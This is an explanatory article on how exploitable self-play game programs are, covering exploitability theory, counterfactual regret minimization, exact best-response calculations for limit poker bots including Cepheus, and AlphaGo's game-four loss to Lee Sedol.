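# How exploitable self-play game programs proved to be once outsiders played them

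## What unexploitable play means and why self-play was expected to reach it

In self-play, a game program improves by playing against current or past copies of itself. Training can start from random moves, without human games to imitate. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) lists backgammon, Go, two-player poker and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II among the games in which some form of self-play has produced powerful programs. Several of those programs have beaten world champions or leading professionals.

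Each of these games has two sides with opposite interests. In such games, a strategy is unexploitable if it does not lose on average to any opponent, whether a champion, an amateur with a strange plan or a program built only to beat it. This standard is stricter than beating champions. There were decent reasons to expect self-play to come close to it. Games against outsiders, who took no part in the training, test whether it did.

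### Game value, equilibrium and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. A strategy specifies a move, or a set of probabilities over moves, for every situation a player could face. Game programs usually store the strategy in a neural network, and researchers then call it a policy. The best response to a strategy is whichever strategy scores highest against it on average.

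Suppose one player must announce a strategy, including its probabilities, before the other chooses. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the starting point of *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026), implies that announcing first is no disadvantage if the player announces the right strategy. The best average result a player can secure is the same whether that player announces first or second. This result is called the game value. The theorem matters for game programs because a deployed program usually has a fixed policy, one that no longer learns while people play it. It is in the position of the player who announced first, and its opponents can study it for as long as they like.

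A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the game value against every opponent. If the rules favour neither side, or the players swap sides, that value is a tie, so an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee:

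exploitability = (best average result any opponent can get against the strategy) − (result that opponent would get if both sides played optimally)

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each, and a win scores one point and a loss minus one. An opponent who always plays paper gains an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points per round. Always playing rock gains 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and always playing scissors gains 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Any mixture of the three earns a weighted average of these numbers, so no strategy does better than always playing paper. Because the game is symmetric, its value is zero, and the player's exploitability is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 points per round. Only a player who chooses each move with probability one third has an exploitability of zero.

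*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the shortfall over both seats when the seats differ, as they do in poker, where the order of betting matters. Poker researchers usually state the result in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mBB/h.

Exploitability measures only the worst case, so a strategy can be perfect by this measure without beating weak players by much. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move one-third of the time only ties on average with somebody who always plays rock. Timbers and colleagues tested a strategy with an exploitability of about 0.00001 in Leduc poker, a toy version with six cards. Its opponent was a program trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, which was slightly more exploitable than a player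 who acts at random. The near-perfect strategy won only 30% of what a best response could have won. In the bluffing game Liar's Dice, the figure was 87%. The size of a program's margin over a poor opponent is therefore not evidence of whether it plays an equilibrium strategy.

### More than two players, and teams

With three or more players, the guarantee disappears. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which every player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium. On a clock face, three players at 12, 4 and 8 are in equilibrium, and so are three players at 1, 5 and 9. But if one player picks 12 from the first set and another picks 1 from the second, they end up close together even though each has played an equilibrium strategy. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, where strategies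 from different equilibria can be combined and still form an equilibrium. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up equilibrium as the goal of their program Pluribus and aimed to beat strong humans consistently.

Team games fall in between, and how much of the theory still applies depends on how well teammates can coordinate. Suppose two teammates and one adversary each secretly choose heads or tails, and the team wins if the teammates match each other and the adversary has chosen the other side. If everybody chooses heads, the team loses, yet neither teammate can help by switching alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, but a useless one for the team, which would win if both teammates switched to tails. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) identifies this defect in the ordinary definition, which ignores the moves that a team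 can make together. The usual fix is to treat the team as one player, a coordinator who acts for all its members.

How well that player can do depends on what the members share. In the coin game, teammates who both see a coin toss hidden from their opponent can choose two heads or two tails with equal chance and win half the time. If each has only a private coin, the best they can guarantee is a quarter. Bridge partners may agree on a plan beforehand but may not communicate during play, as *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021) points out. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) states that a team with enough communication can secure the full value of the game between two single players.

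Dota 2, a game of five against five, comes near that favourable end, at least as OpenAI's program played it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. Teammates share their vision of the map, so the copies received nearly identical observations. Training also subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own, which made the rewards zero-sum. It is therefore reasonable to treat the match as a contest between two sides, and exploitability still means how far the best coordinated team of five could push the program's average result below the game value. Each copy drew its own actions at random, without a shared source of randomness hidden from the opponents. Chance events in the match that all five observed could partly replace one, so the resulting loss is probably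 small.

### The AlphaZero loop

Much of the record in Go and poker comes from programs trained with one of two loops. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learns chess, shogi or Go from the rules alone.

AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's weights start out random. Before each move, the program runs a tree search, a series of simulated continuations from the current position. Each simulation favors moves that the program has tried little so far, that have a high p, and that have led to good evaluations. Go programmers measure the amount of search in visits, the number of positions the program examines before it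 moves. The visit counts at the end of the search give a new set of move probabilities, π, from which the program draws its move. It plays both sides this way until the game ends with a result z.

Training then adjusts the weights θ to minimise (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖², which moves v towards z and p towards π, while the last term keeps the weights small. The adjusted network plays the next games. Search improves on the network's first guess, the network learns to predict the search's result, and the next search starts from a better guess.

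An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, generated its training games with the best version so far, and a new version replaced it only after winning 55% of their test games. Silver and colleagues dropped this test for AlphaZero, which always plays with its latest weights and never averages its current strategy with past ones.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, and good play requires bluffing at the right frequency. The standard method for poker is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. CFR treats all deals that a player cannot tell apart as one situation and keeps a running total of regret for every action in every situation.

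Two copies begin by playing at random. After each round, the algorithm works out how much more each action would have earned than the current strategy did, given how the opponent was playing. This difference is the action's regret, and the algorithm adds it to a running total for that action. In the next round, each copy chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, or at random if no total is positive. Against the rock-paper-scissors player from before, a learner who starts by playing each action one third of the time earns nothing on average. Paper would have earned 0.1 more, rock the same and scissors 0.1 less, so the learner's next strategy is always paper. An opponent who is also learning will soon answer with scissors. The current strategies can keep changing like this for a long time, but the theorem is about the average of all the strategies played so far.

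Regrets are called "counterfactual" because each is weighted by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to the situation, leaving out the player's own choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this keeps the updates going in situations that rarely arise. For example, a player who has almost stopped raising still learns what to do after raising.

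Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's average regret after T rounds is at most Δ·N·√A/√T, where Δ is the range of payoffs, N is the number of situations in which that player must act, and A is the largest number of actions in any of them. If both players' average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by being the only one to abandon their average strategy. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves both bounds.

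The full game was too large to solve, so they solved an abstraction, a smaller version that merges similar cards. It had about 1.65 × 10¹² states, compared with 9.17 × 10¹⁷ for two-player limit Texas hold'em. They ran two billion rounds in less than 14 days on four processors. Against the resulting strategy, an opponent confined to the abstraction could win no more than 2.2 mBB/h. They warned that an opponent outside it might still win more.

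### The case for expecting an equilibrium

Part of the argument for self-play is that if perfect learners settle on any policy, that policy is an equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, call Nash equilibria the fixed points of rational self-play. In a symmetric zero-sum game, no other policy beats an equilibrium policy on average, so even the best response to it gains nothing and its exploitability is zero. The argument does not establish whether self-play settles at all.

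Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is an idealised form of self-play in which each player in every round chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that these averages converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. But Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play does not converge in every game, as *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) recounts.

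Robinson's theorem guarantees eventual convergence to equilibrium but very little about its speed. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the distance to equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so that four times the rounds would halve it. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, refuted this with a game of ten moves per side in which the distance shrinks only as one over the cube root, even though no ties between best responses occur after the first round. Abernethy and colleagues then showed that no fixed exponent holds for all games. One of their games has 76 moves per side and an eighth-root rate, so halving the distance takes 256 times as many rounds. They built these games to converge slowly, and experiments had long suggested that Karlin's rate was typical. Still, a guarantee of eventual convergence is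 weak support for a claim about a program trained for only a few months.

A looser argument was probably more influential in practice. A self-play program plays millions of games against an opponent exactly as strong as itself. If it has a weakness that is easy to exploit, a copy should find the exploit by chance, win with it and repeat it, and training should then produce a defence. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) states this expectation before testing it on KataGo, a Go program trained in the AlphaZero manner. The paper also cites an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises. Non-transitive cycles, in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, should therefore be less of a problem for strong programs.

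Self-play may not easily expose a program's errors, because a copy has the same network as its opponent and so misjudges the same positions. If the network wrongly rates a position as lost for the attacker, the attacking copy will avoid it, and the error can go unpunished. AlphaZero adds noise to its move probabilities during training, which helps, but noise will rarely produce a trick that needs fifty unlikely-looking moves in a row.

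### What practical training leaves out

The convergence proofs rest on conditions that large self-play systems meet only in part, or not at all.

The most visible omission is averaging over past versions. If each new version is the best response to the previous version alone, self-play in rock-paper-scissors cycles endlessly through rock, paper and scissors, with every version beating its predecessor in every round. After 300 versions, the average plays each move one third of the time, but the latest version loses every round to an opponent who knows which move it plays. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) states that self-play assumes a version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones, which is not true in non-transitive games. Better algorithms do not always avoid this problem. *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret-Matching Algorithms in Games*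 (2023) reports that the current strategies of several close relatives of CFR failed to converge even in games with a single equilibrium.

Heinrich and Silver tested how much the averaging matters when neural networks do the learning. Their program used one network to learn a best response to the other players' past behaviour and a second to approximate the average of the program's own past best responses by imitating them. In Leduc poker it approached equilibrium, whereas common reinforcement learning methods diverged. It also diverged when the second network learned only from a recent window of the program's behaviour. Berner and colleagues used a partial substitute for averaging when they trained OpenAI's Dota 2 program. The latest policy played itself in 80% of games and older policies in the other 20%. This rewarded the program for still being able to beat older versions, but the public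 played against the latest policy alone, not an average that included earlier ones.

The objection is weaker for Go and chess because both players see the whole board. An optimal strategy therefore exists that never randomises, and a single network with search could in principle play it. Averaging might still have protected against forgetting in these games.

The proofs also assume best responses. Fictitious play tolerates approximate ones, as Heinrich and Silver note, so small errors do little harm. But a network that takes small steps towards whatever won its recent games may miss a whole line of attack, and its response is then far from the best one against an opponent vulnerable to that attack.

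AlphaZero's training also covers far less of the game than the theory assumes. Robinson's theorem supposes that the players compare all their options in every round, and CFR in its basic form keeps a record for every situation in the game it solves. AlphaZero learns from positions that occur in its own games. Silver and colleagues trained it for 700,000 steps on batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions in all, while Timbers and colleagues put the number of decision points in Go at roughly 10¹⁷⁰. To play well in unfamiliar positions, the network must therefore generalise from those it has seen. It is designed to do so, and search corrects some of its errors during play, so the ratio alone proves little, but no theorem guarantees that it will generalise well.

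### What a win or a loss can establish

Exploitability is a maximum over all possible opponents, but a match involves only one. If an opponent gains an average of 0.05 per game above the game value, the program's exploitability is at least 0.05 and may be much higher. A win by the program sets no upper bound on its exploitability. The rock-paper-scissors player with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 beats somebody who always plays scissors by an average of 0.1 per round, but this doesn't make the player any less exploitable. Similarly, AlphaZero lost none of its 100 match games against the chess program Stockfish, but that result doesn't limit how much a different opponent could gain against it.

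The bound applies to average results, so a single lost match can also be bad luck. Zinkevich and colleagues calculate that a poker player who is better by 10 mBB/h needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

A deliberate search for weaknesses gives better lower bounds on exploitability than ordinary matches do. Once a program's policy is fixed, beating it becomes a single-player learning problem, so researchers can train a second program (the adversary) solely to beat the fixed one (the victim). Even so, the bound can be loose. Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against a very simple victim, a no-limit poker player who always calls, and it won only 69% of the available winnings. In chess, their method beat an early version of an AlphaZero replica but failed against later ones. They attributed the failure to the adversary never winning a game it could learn from.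 If so, the failed attack is poor evidence that the later versions were hard to exploit.

In games like chess and Go, a program that always answers the same moves in the same way is maximally exploitable if it has even one losing line, because an opponent can repeat that line in every game. By this measure, Timbers and colleagues observe, a strong chess player with one obscure weakness is no better than a player who always resigns. They propose also measuring how much training an adversary needs to find the weakness, and Wang and colleagues likewise track how much computing the adversary uses alongside its win rate.

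An upper bound on exploitability requires either a proof, such as the regret bound for CFR, or an exact best response, which conventionally means working through the entire game. Nobody can do that for Go or for no-limit poker, which has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Two-player limit poker has roughly 10¹⁴, and *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced methods that made the calculation just about feasible.

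## Limit poker to 2015: exploitability computed exactly

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker. Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and there are four rounds of betting. Every bet has a fixed size, and a round allows at most four bets and raises. These rules make it the smallest form of poker that people play competitively.

Working through the entire game to find the best response to a program would take about ten years at three billion states per second. Until 2011, researchers therefore had to judge their poker programs by matches. One of these programs, Polaris, beat professionals in 2008, but nobody knew how much a perfect opponent could have won from it.

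### How the accelerated calculation works

A best response calculation works backwards from the end of a hand. Suppose the best responder holds a pair of nines when the betting ends. The value of holding nines there depends on the size of the pot and on how likely the opponent's strategy was to reach this point with each possible pair of cards. At each of the responder's earlier decisions, the calculation picks the action with the highest value. At the opponent's decisions and at each deal, it adds up the values of the branches. The total at the start of the hand, averaged over the two seats, is the strategy's exploitability.

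Johanson and colleagues kept this calculation but removed most of the repetition. Much of the game's size comes from the private cards, since the same bets and shared cards can occur with more than a million combinations of private hands. The opponent can't see whether the responder holds a pair of nines or a seven and a two, so the opponent's betting probabilities are the same in both cases. The new method steps through only what both players can see, looks up the opponent's strategy once in each public situation, and evaluates all of the responder's hands (up to 1,326) together. The team estimated that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

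The next speedup comes at the showdown, when the players compare cards. With five shared cards on the table, each player could hold any of 1,081 pairs, so checking every hand against every other takes over a million comparisons. The faster method sorts the hands by strength and goes through the list once, tracking how likely the opponent is to hold a weaker or stronger hand. Two players can't hold the same card, so it subtracts the opponent's hands that contain either of the responder's cards, then adds back the one hand that contains both, which it has subtracted twice. The result is the same, and the evaluation runs 7.7 times faster.

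Suits have no rank in poker, so many deals differ only by a swap of suits, such as hearts for spades. Analysing one deal from each group of equivalent deals, and weighting it by the size of the group, makes the public part of the game 21.5 times smaller. This shortcut works only if the bot plays equivalent deals identically.

The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent pieces, each covering play from the first three shared cards onward. Each piece takes about four and a half minutes. One processor would need 76 days, but 72 processors finished in just over a day.

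None of these steps is an approximation, so the result is exact apart from rounding error. As a check, the figure for a bot that always raises matched one that a poker forum user had calculated independently in 2007. The method requires the bot's complete strategy, so the team had to work with the programmers of rival bots.

### Competition bots and Polaris

Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of seven bots from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Most entrants solved an abstraction and then played its solution in the full game. The table lists each bot's exploitability and its average result, with a 95% confidence interval, against Rockhopper, the top-ranked bot. All figures are in mBB/h.

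| Bot | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper did not lose to any of the other six programs, so these matches gave no sign that it was exploitable. But a best response would have won 300 mBB/h from it, 40% of what a player loses by folding every hand. Hyperborean.IRO was less than half as exploitable but still lost narrowly to Rockhopper.

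Matches revealed that Littlerock was weak, but not how weak. Johanson's doctoral thesis, *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (2016), adds results against two more of the bots. The worst loss was 125 mBB/h, to PULPO, which is less than a third of Littlerock's true exploitability. PULPO's programmer had accepted higher exploitability in return for larger winnings from weak opponents, rather than trying to approximate an equilibrium. PULPO won the event that ranked bots by total winnings.

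By professionals' rule of thumb, a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mBB/h. Even the least exploitable bot could have lost more than two and a half times that. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent was unlikely to win as much without knowing the whole strategy in advance. That is a reasonable guess about human opponents, but it depends on the strategy staying secret.

Polaris is the most striking case because of its record against people. In 2008 it played six 500-hand matches against pairs of specialists in this form of poker, including Matt Hawrilenko, whom other professionals widely considered the best in the world. To reduce luck, the two humans in each match played separate copies of Polaris, and the cards dealt to one human were dealt to Polaris in the other human's game. Polaris won three matches, lost two and tied one. None of the raw results was statistically significant,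 and its average lead over all six matches was about 33 mBB/h, roughly one standard error. Johanson later reanalysed five of the matches with a method that removes more of the luck and found a significant advantage for Polaris in three, so it was probably the better player in those matches.

During a match, Polaris switched between five strategies according to how its opponents were playing. Johanson and colleagues measured each strategy separately, but not the combination, and found exploitabilities from 227 to 264 mBB/h. Johanson calls Polaris "shockingly exploitable by human standards". Since Polaris used one of the five in any given hand, a perfect opponent could not have averaged much more than 264 mBB/h against the combination. Such an opponent might have won less, because it couldn't target a strategy's particular weaknesses without knowing which strategy was in use.

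### When more training made the strategy worse

The obvious explanation for these numbers is that the abstractions were too coarse. The largest Polaris strategies distinguished 266 million situations, while the full game has about 50,000 times as many, even after merging equivalent suits. The bot must play any two hands in the same group identically, so an opponent who can tell them apart may profit.

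Johanson and colleagues ran counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) in two abstractions of poker, each with about 57 million situations, and measured exploitability in the full game as training went on. It fell quickly and then slowly rose, although the strategies kept getting closer to equilibrium inside their abstractions. According to Johanson's thesis, exploitability in one abstraction fell to 277 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h) within the first hour and then climbed to 305. In the other it fell to 241 and climbed to 289. The team compared this to overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. Here both copies of the program treated the same groups of different hands as identical, so later training refined the strategy against an opponent with the same limitation.

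A later experiment in the thesis separates the effect of the abstraction from the effect of the training opponent. In the CFR-BR algorithm, the learner still merges hands, but its training opponent distinguishes every hand and, in the later betting rounds, plays a best response to the learner's current strategy. In the same two abstractions, exploitability fell from 305 to 93 mBB/h and from 289 to 61. The merged hands can therefore account for at most 93 and 61 mBB/h of the original figures. The rest came from training against a copy that merged the same hands.

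CFR-BR's strategies lost to the ordinary CFR strategies from the same abstractions by 17 to 26 mBB/h, even though the CFR strategies were three to five times as exploitable. A researcher who chose between the two methods by playing them against each other would have picked the worse approximation to equilibrium.

Another result suggested that an exact solution of the abstraction was the wrong target. Some of Polaris's strategies came from a game altered to pay the winner 7% extra, which was meant to make them more aggressive. In the real game, one of these strategies had an exploitability of 227, compared with 235 for the strategy from the unaltered game. Johanson and colleagues suggested that the change might have masked some errors from the abstraction, but did not establish the cause.

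In limit hold'em, exploitability fell consistently as abstractions grew, although earlier work on toy poker games had found cases where a finer abstraction gave a much more exploitable strategy. In 2011 the University of Alberta group used an abstraction with 5.8 billion situations. Ordinary CFR produced a strategy in it that was exploitable for 104 mBB/h, and CFR-BR produced one exploitable for 37. A still larger abstraction, which merged no hands until the final round, lowered exploitability to 26.6. From this trend, Johanson concluded that reaching 1 mBB/h would take an abstraction as large as the game itself.

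### Cepheus

The group then solved the full game without merging any hands that differ strategically. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) announced the result and named the program Cepheus. Even with equivalent suits merged, the game had 1.38 × 10¹³ decision points, about a thousand times more than any poker game solved before. Storing the strategy and regrets in the usual format would have taken 262 terabytes.

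Cepheus was computed with CFR+, a variant of CFR by the independent programmer Oskari Tammelin. In ordinary CFR, an action that does badly for a long time builds up a large negative regret, which has to rise above zero before the program tries the action again. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, so the program tries an action again as soon as it proves useful. It also updates every decision point in every round of training, whereas most large CFR programs updated only a sample. Tammelin's compression scheme reduced the storage to 10.9 terabytes, spread over the disks of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. The computers completed 1,579 rounds in 68.5 days, using about 900 core-years.

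The accelerated best response calculation put Cepheus's exploitability at 0.986 mBB/h. The best bot of 2010 had been about 137 times as exploitable. The same calculation showed that the game is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mBB/h to the dealer, because Cepheus wins at least 87.7 on average as the dealer against any opponent and loses at most 89.7 on average in the other seat.

Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially" solved because 0.986 is not zero. To decide how small an error would be negligible, they imagined somebody who plays 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, every day for 70 years, and who always plays the best response without a mistake. This person plays about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime has a standard error of

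5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds, or 0.64 mBB/h.

To be 95% sure of finishing ahead after a lifetime of play, the player needs an expected gain of 1.64 standard errors, or about 1.05 mBB/h. Cepheus loses slightly less than that to a perfect opponent, who would therefore have more than a one in twenty chance of being behind. By the same arithmetic, a perfect opponent would need only about 3,700 hands against the best 2010 bot to be 95% sure of finishing ahead.

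The threshold for calling the game essentially solved is a convention, and a perfect opponent would still beat Cepheus on average. But no opponent can average more than 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game against it, even after studying its complete strategy.

Theory alone did not justify the strategy the group published. In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) proved a regret bound for the new update rule, but according to Johanson the known convergence guarantee for CFR+ was no better than the one for CFR, and nobody had proved that CFR+'s current strategy converges. The group also computed the average strategy. Because they could measure the exploitability of both, they could safely discard the average strategy when it proved more exploitable.

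Cepheus is good evidence that self-play can come very close to equilibrium in a game people actually play. It had two advantages that most later self-play programs lacked: its training covered every decision point in the game, and its makers could calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win against it. The abstracted bots had only the second advantage, and that calculation showed how exploitable they were and that further training was making them worse.

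## AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol in game four, March 2016

Go is far too large to calculate how exploitable a program is, as was done for limit poker, so the evidence about Go programs comes from games. The best-known early example is AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in game four of their five-game match in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, won the other four games.

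In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Players capture opposing stones by surrounding them. Black moves first, so White received 7.5 points in compensation in the Seoul match, and the half point ruled out a draw.

### Human games first, self-play second

AlphaGo is only a partial test of self-play because its training began with human games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The team first trained a policy network to predict strong human players' moves, using almost 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network chose the human's move in 57% of the test positions.

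A copy of this network then improved over a day of self-play, in about 1.28 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Varying the opponents kept it from adapting too closely to its current version. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

The third stage produced a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The network memorized the results when trained on human games, so Silver and colleagues instead generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. In each game, the human-trained network played the first part, one move was chosen at random, and the self-play network finished. Even the self-play data therefore came largely from positions produced by human-like play.

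During a match, a tree search combined AlphaGo's networks. The policy network that steered the search had learned only from human games, and it worked better in that role than the stronger self-play copy. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the Seoul version as similar in most regards to the earlier one. However, its networks were larger, and its value network learned, over several rounds of training, from fast games that the whole program played against itself.

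Their paper also states that a later program played "the exact version" that had beaten Lee. The forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, started by the user wineandgolover, contains notes on a June 2016 talk by DeepMind's Aja Huang that give the Seoul program a single version number, 18. Both details suggest that the same program played all five games, though neither confirms that DeepMind changed nothing between them. If the program was unchanged, only Lee could learn from one game to the next.

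### Moves 78 to 87

AlphaGo played black in game four and held a strong position for the first half, according to the match log in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* by DeepMind's chief executive (Hassabis, 2016). Lee was following a plan he had tried without success since game two. The professional commentator Michael Redmond told Garlock, managing editor of the *American Go E-Journal*, that the plan was to take secure territory early and invade at the last minute.

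With move 78, Lee wedged a stone between black stones in the middle of the board. AlphaGo answered badly and resigned after move 180. In a post after the match, Google put the chance of anybody playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000, the same figure it gave for a celebrated move by AlphaGo in game two. The number presumably came from the policy network trained on human games, which outputs such probabilities.

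Hassabis tweeted on the day of the game that AlphaGo's mistake was move 79. In tweets that us-patent.info reproduces, he added that the value network estimated AlphaGo's winning chances at around 70% at that move, and that the estimate "dived" only at move 87. The program therefore relied on an estimate that was too high for eight moves.

Inverse relayed a report from the venue that some of AlphaGo's moves looked more like mistakes than strategy. Programs of this type often play strangely when they are behind, because they maximize the probability of winning and ignore the margin. If every sound move leads to a narrow loss, a crude threat can score better, since the program wins whenever the simulated opponent fails to answer it. AlphaGo's search judged positions partly by playing them out with a fast, crude policy that predicted human moves less than a third of the time, so its simulated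 opponents must often have failed to answer. This plausibly explains the odd moves, but they matter less than move 79, which had already damaged AlphaGo's position.

### How a tree search overlooks a move

Each simulation works its way down a tree of possible continuations. At every position, it follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is Q, the average evaluation from earlier simulations that went through that move. The other is a bonus for exploration:

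bonus = c · P · √(visits to all moves in the position) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here c is a constant and P is the prior, the probability that the policy network gives the move before any search. Suppose two of Lee's possible moves have priors of 0.2 and 0.0001. After 1,999 visits, the first move's bonus is still as large as the second's with no visits. Unless the likelier moves look bad for Lee, the search can spend thousands of simulations on them before it tries the unlikely one. A single visit then halves the unlikely move's bonus, so a first evaluation that is bad for Lee can postpone the second visit for a long time. AlphaGo rescaled the network's probabilities before using them, so the ratio in game four may have been less extreme. With unlimited time the search would examine every move thoroughly, but AlphaGo usually had about a minute per move.

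This may explain why AlphaGo did not prepare for move 78, but it cannot fully explain AlphaGo's reply at move 79, because Lee had already played his move and the search no longer had to find it.

One remaining handicap was a lack of earlier analysis. After each move by the opponent, AlphaGo keeps the part of its search tree below that move, so it starts with many simulations if it expected the move and almost none if it had neglected it. The program did not make up for this by thinking longer. The forum discussion with Solomon in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* cites a chart on which AlphaGo took its usual minute or so over move 79 and more time only at move 87.

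Errors in the value network could also have kept the search favoring a bad move. Suppose Lee has one strong answer to a possible AlphaGo reply that leaves AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning, while all his other answers leave it 70%. If the strong answer has a low prior and receives one visit in a hundred, the average is 0.99 × 70 + 0.01 × 20 = 69.5%, and the reply looks safe. Further simulations correct the average if the value network's estimate for the strong answer is accurate. If that estimate is also too high, averaging in more evaluations with the same error does not help until the search reaches positions deep enough for the damage to be obvious.

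Huang offered two possible causes in his talk. The right answer may have been too deep in the search tree, or the value network may have seen too few similar positions in training. He left the question open, and the same two possible causes come up again with later Go programs.

### Whether move 78 worked

AlphaGo probably had a good answer to Lee's move, which many professionals called "divine". Solomon argues that AlphaGo should have played at L10 instead of K10, the point next to it, and that Lee would then have come out worse. This is thin evidence. Solomon is an amateur, and points out that the professionals Gu Li and Ke Jie did not consider L10 when they reviewed the move in their video streams. Another poster reports that An Younggil, who was also watching, said he had missed it.

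DeepMind's later program is better evidence. Huang said in June that the latest version answered Lee's move 78 correctly, and according to an account of his talk hosted by O'Reilly, it also kept Black's advantage. Outsiders could not test that version, but the claim agrees with Hassabis's statement on the day of the game that AlphaGo's mistake was move 79. If the claim is right, move 78 was very hard to answer but did not force a win, and AlphaGo misjudged the position that followed.

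### How much one loss in five proves

AlphaGo's loss in game four is evidence of an error mainly because the program seems to have given away a good position. A loss alone does not prove an error. Without draws, one colour must win under perfect play, so a perfect player with the other colour can lose to another perfect player.

Five games are also too few to estimate how often AlphaGo made such errors. Its four wins give a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 99.5% for its chance of beating Lee in a single game. A program that lost only one game in twenty to him would still lose at least one game in 23% of five-game matches. An earlier version won all five of its formal games against Fan Hui but lost two of five faster, informal ones, in which the players had at most 30 seconds per move. On this reading, AlphaGo made occasional tactical mistakes like any strong player, and more training or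 more search would make them rarer.

The way AlphaGo lost suggests a more systematic weakness, because the value network's estimate stayed wrong through a whole sequence of moves. Redmond thought that AlphaGo's move 48 in game five looked like a mistake similar to the one in game four, although Hassabis acknowledged in his log that an early move that looked wrong may have been a good new idea. If the network misjudged a whole class of positions, an opponent who knew which ones could steer towards them in every game, and AlphaGo's average result could be far worse than the match suggested.

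Lee did not show that he could repeat his win in game four. He lost game five, and because AlphaGo's search contained random elements, it might have replied differently even if he had played the same moves again. DeepMind never released the program, so outsiders could not try to repeat the win.

### "Delusions"

DeepMind's later account supports the view that the loss came from a systematic weakness. In *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, published in Communications of the ACM, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, discussed what he had called "delusions", persistent holes in the program's evaluation that led it into mistakes. His team had collected 100 positions where these delusions occurred. Silver did not name game four as an example, but the description fits it well.

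AlphaZero evaluated all 100 positions correctly. According to Silver, it needed only more rounds of ordinary self-play, with no special training for those positions. When his team restarted training from new random weights, the program corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order.

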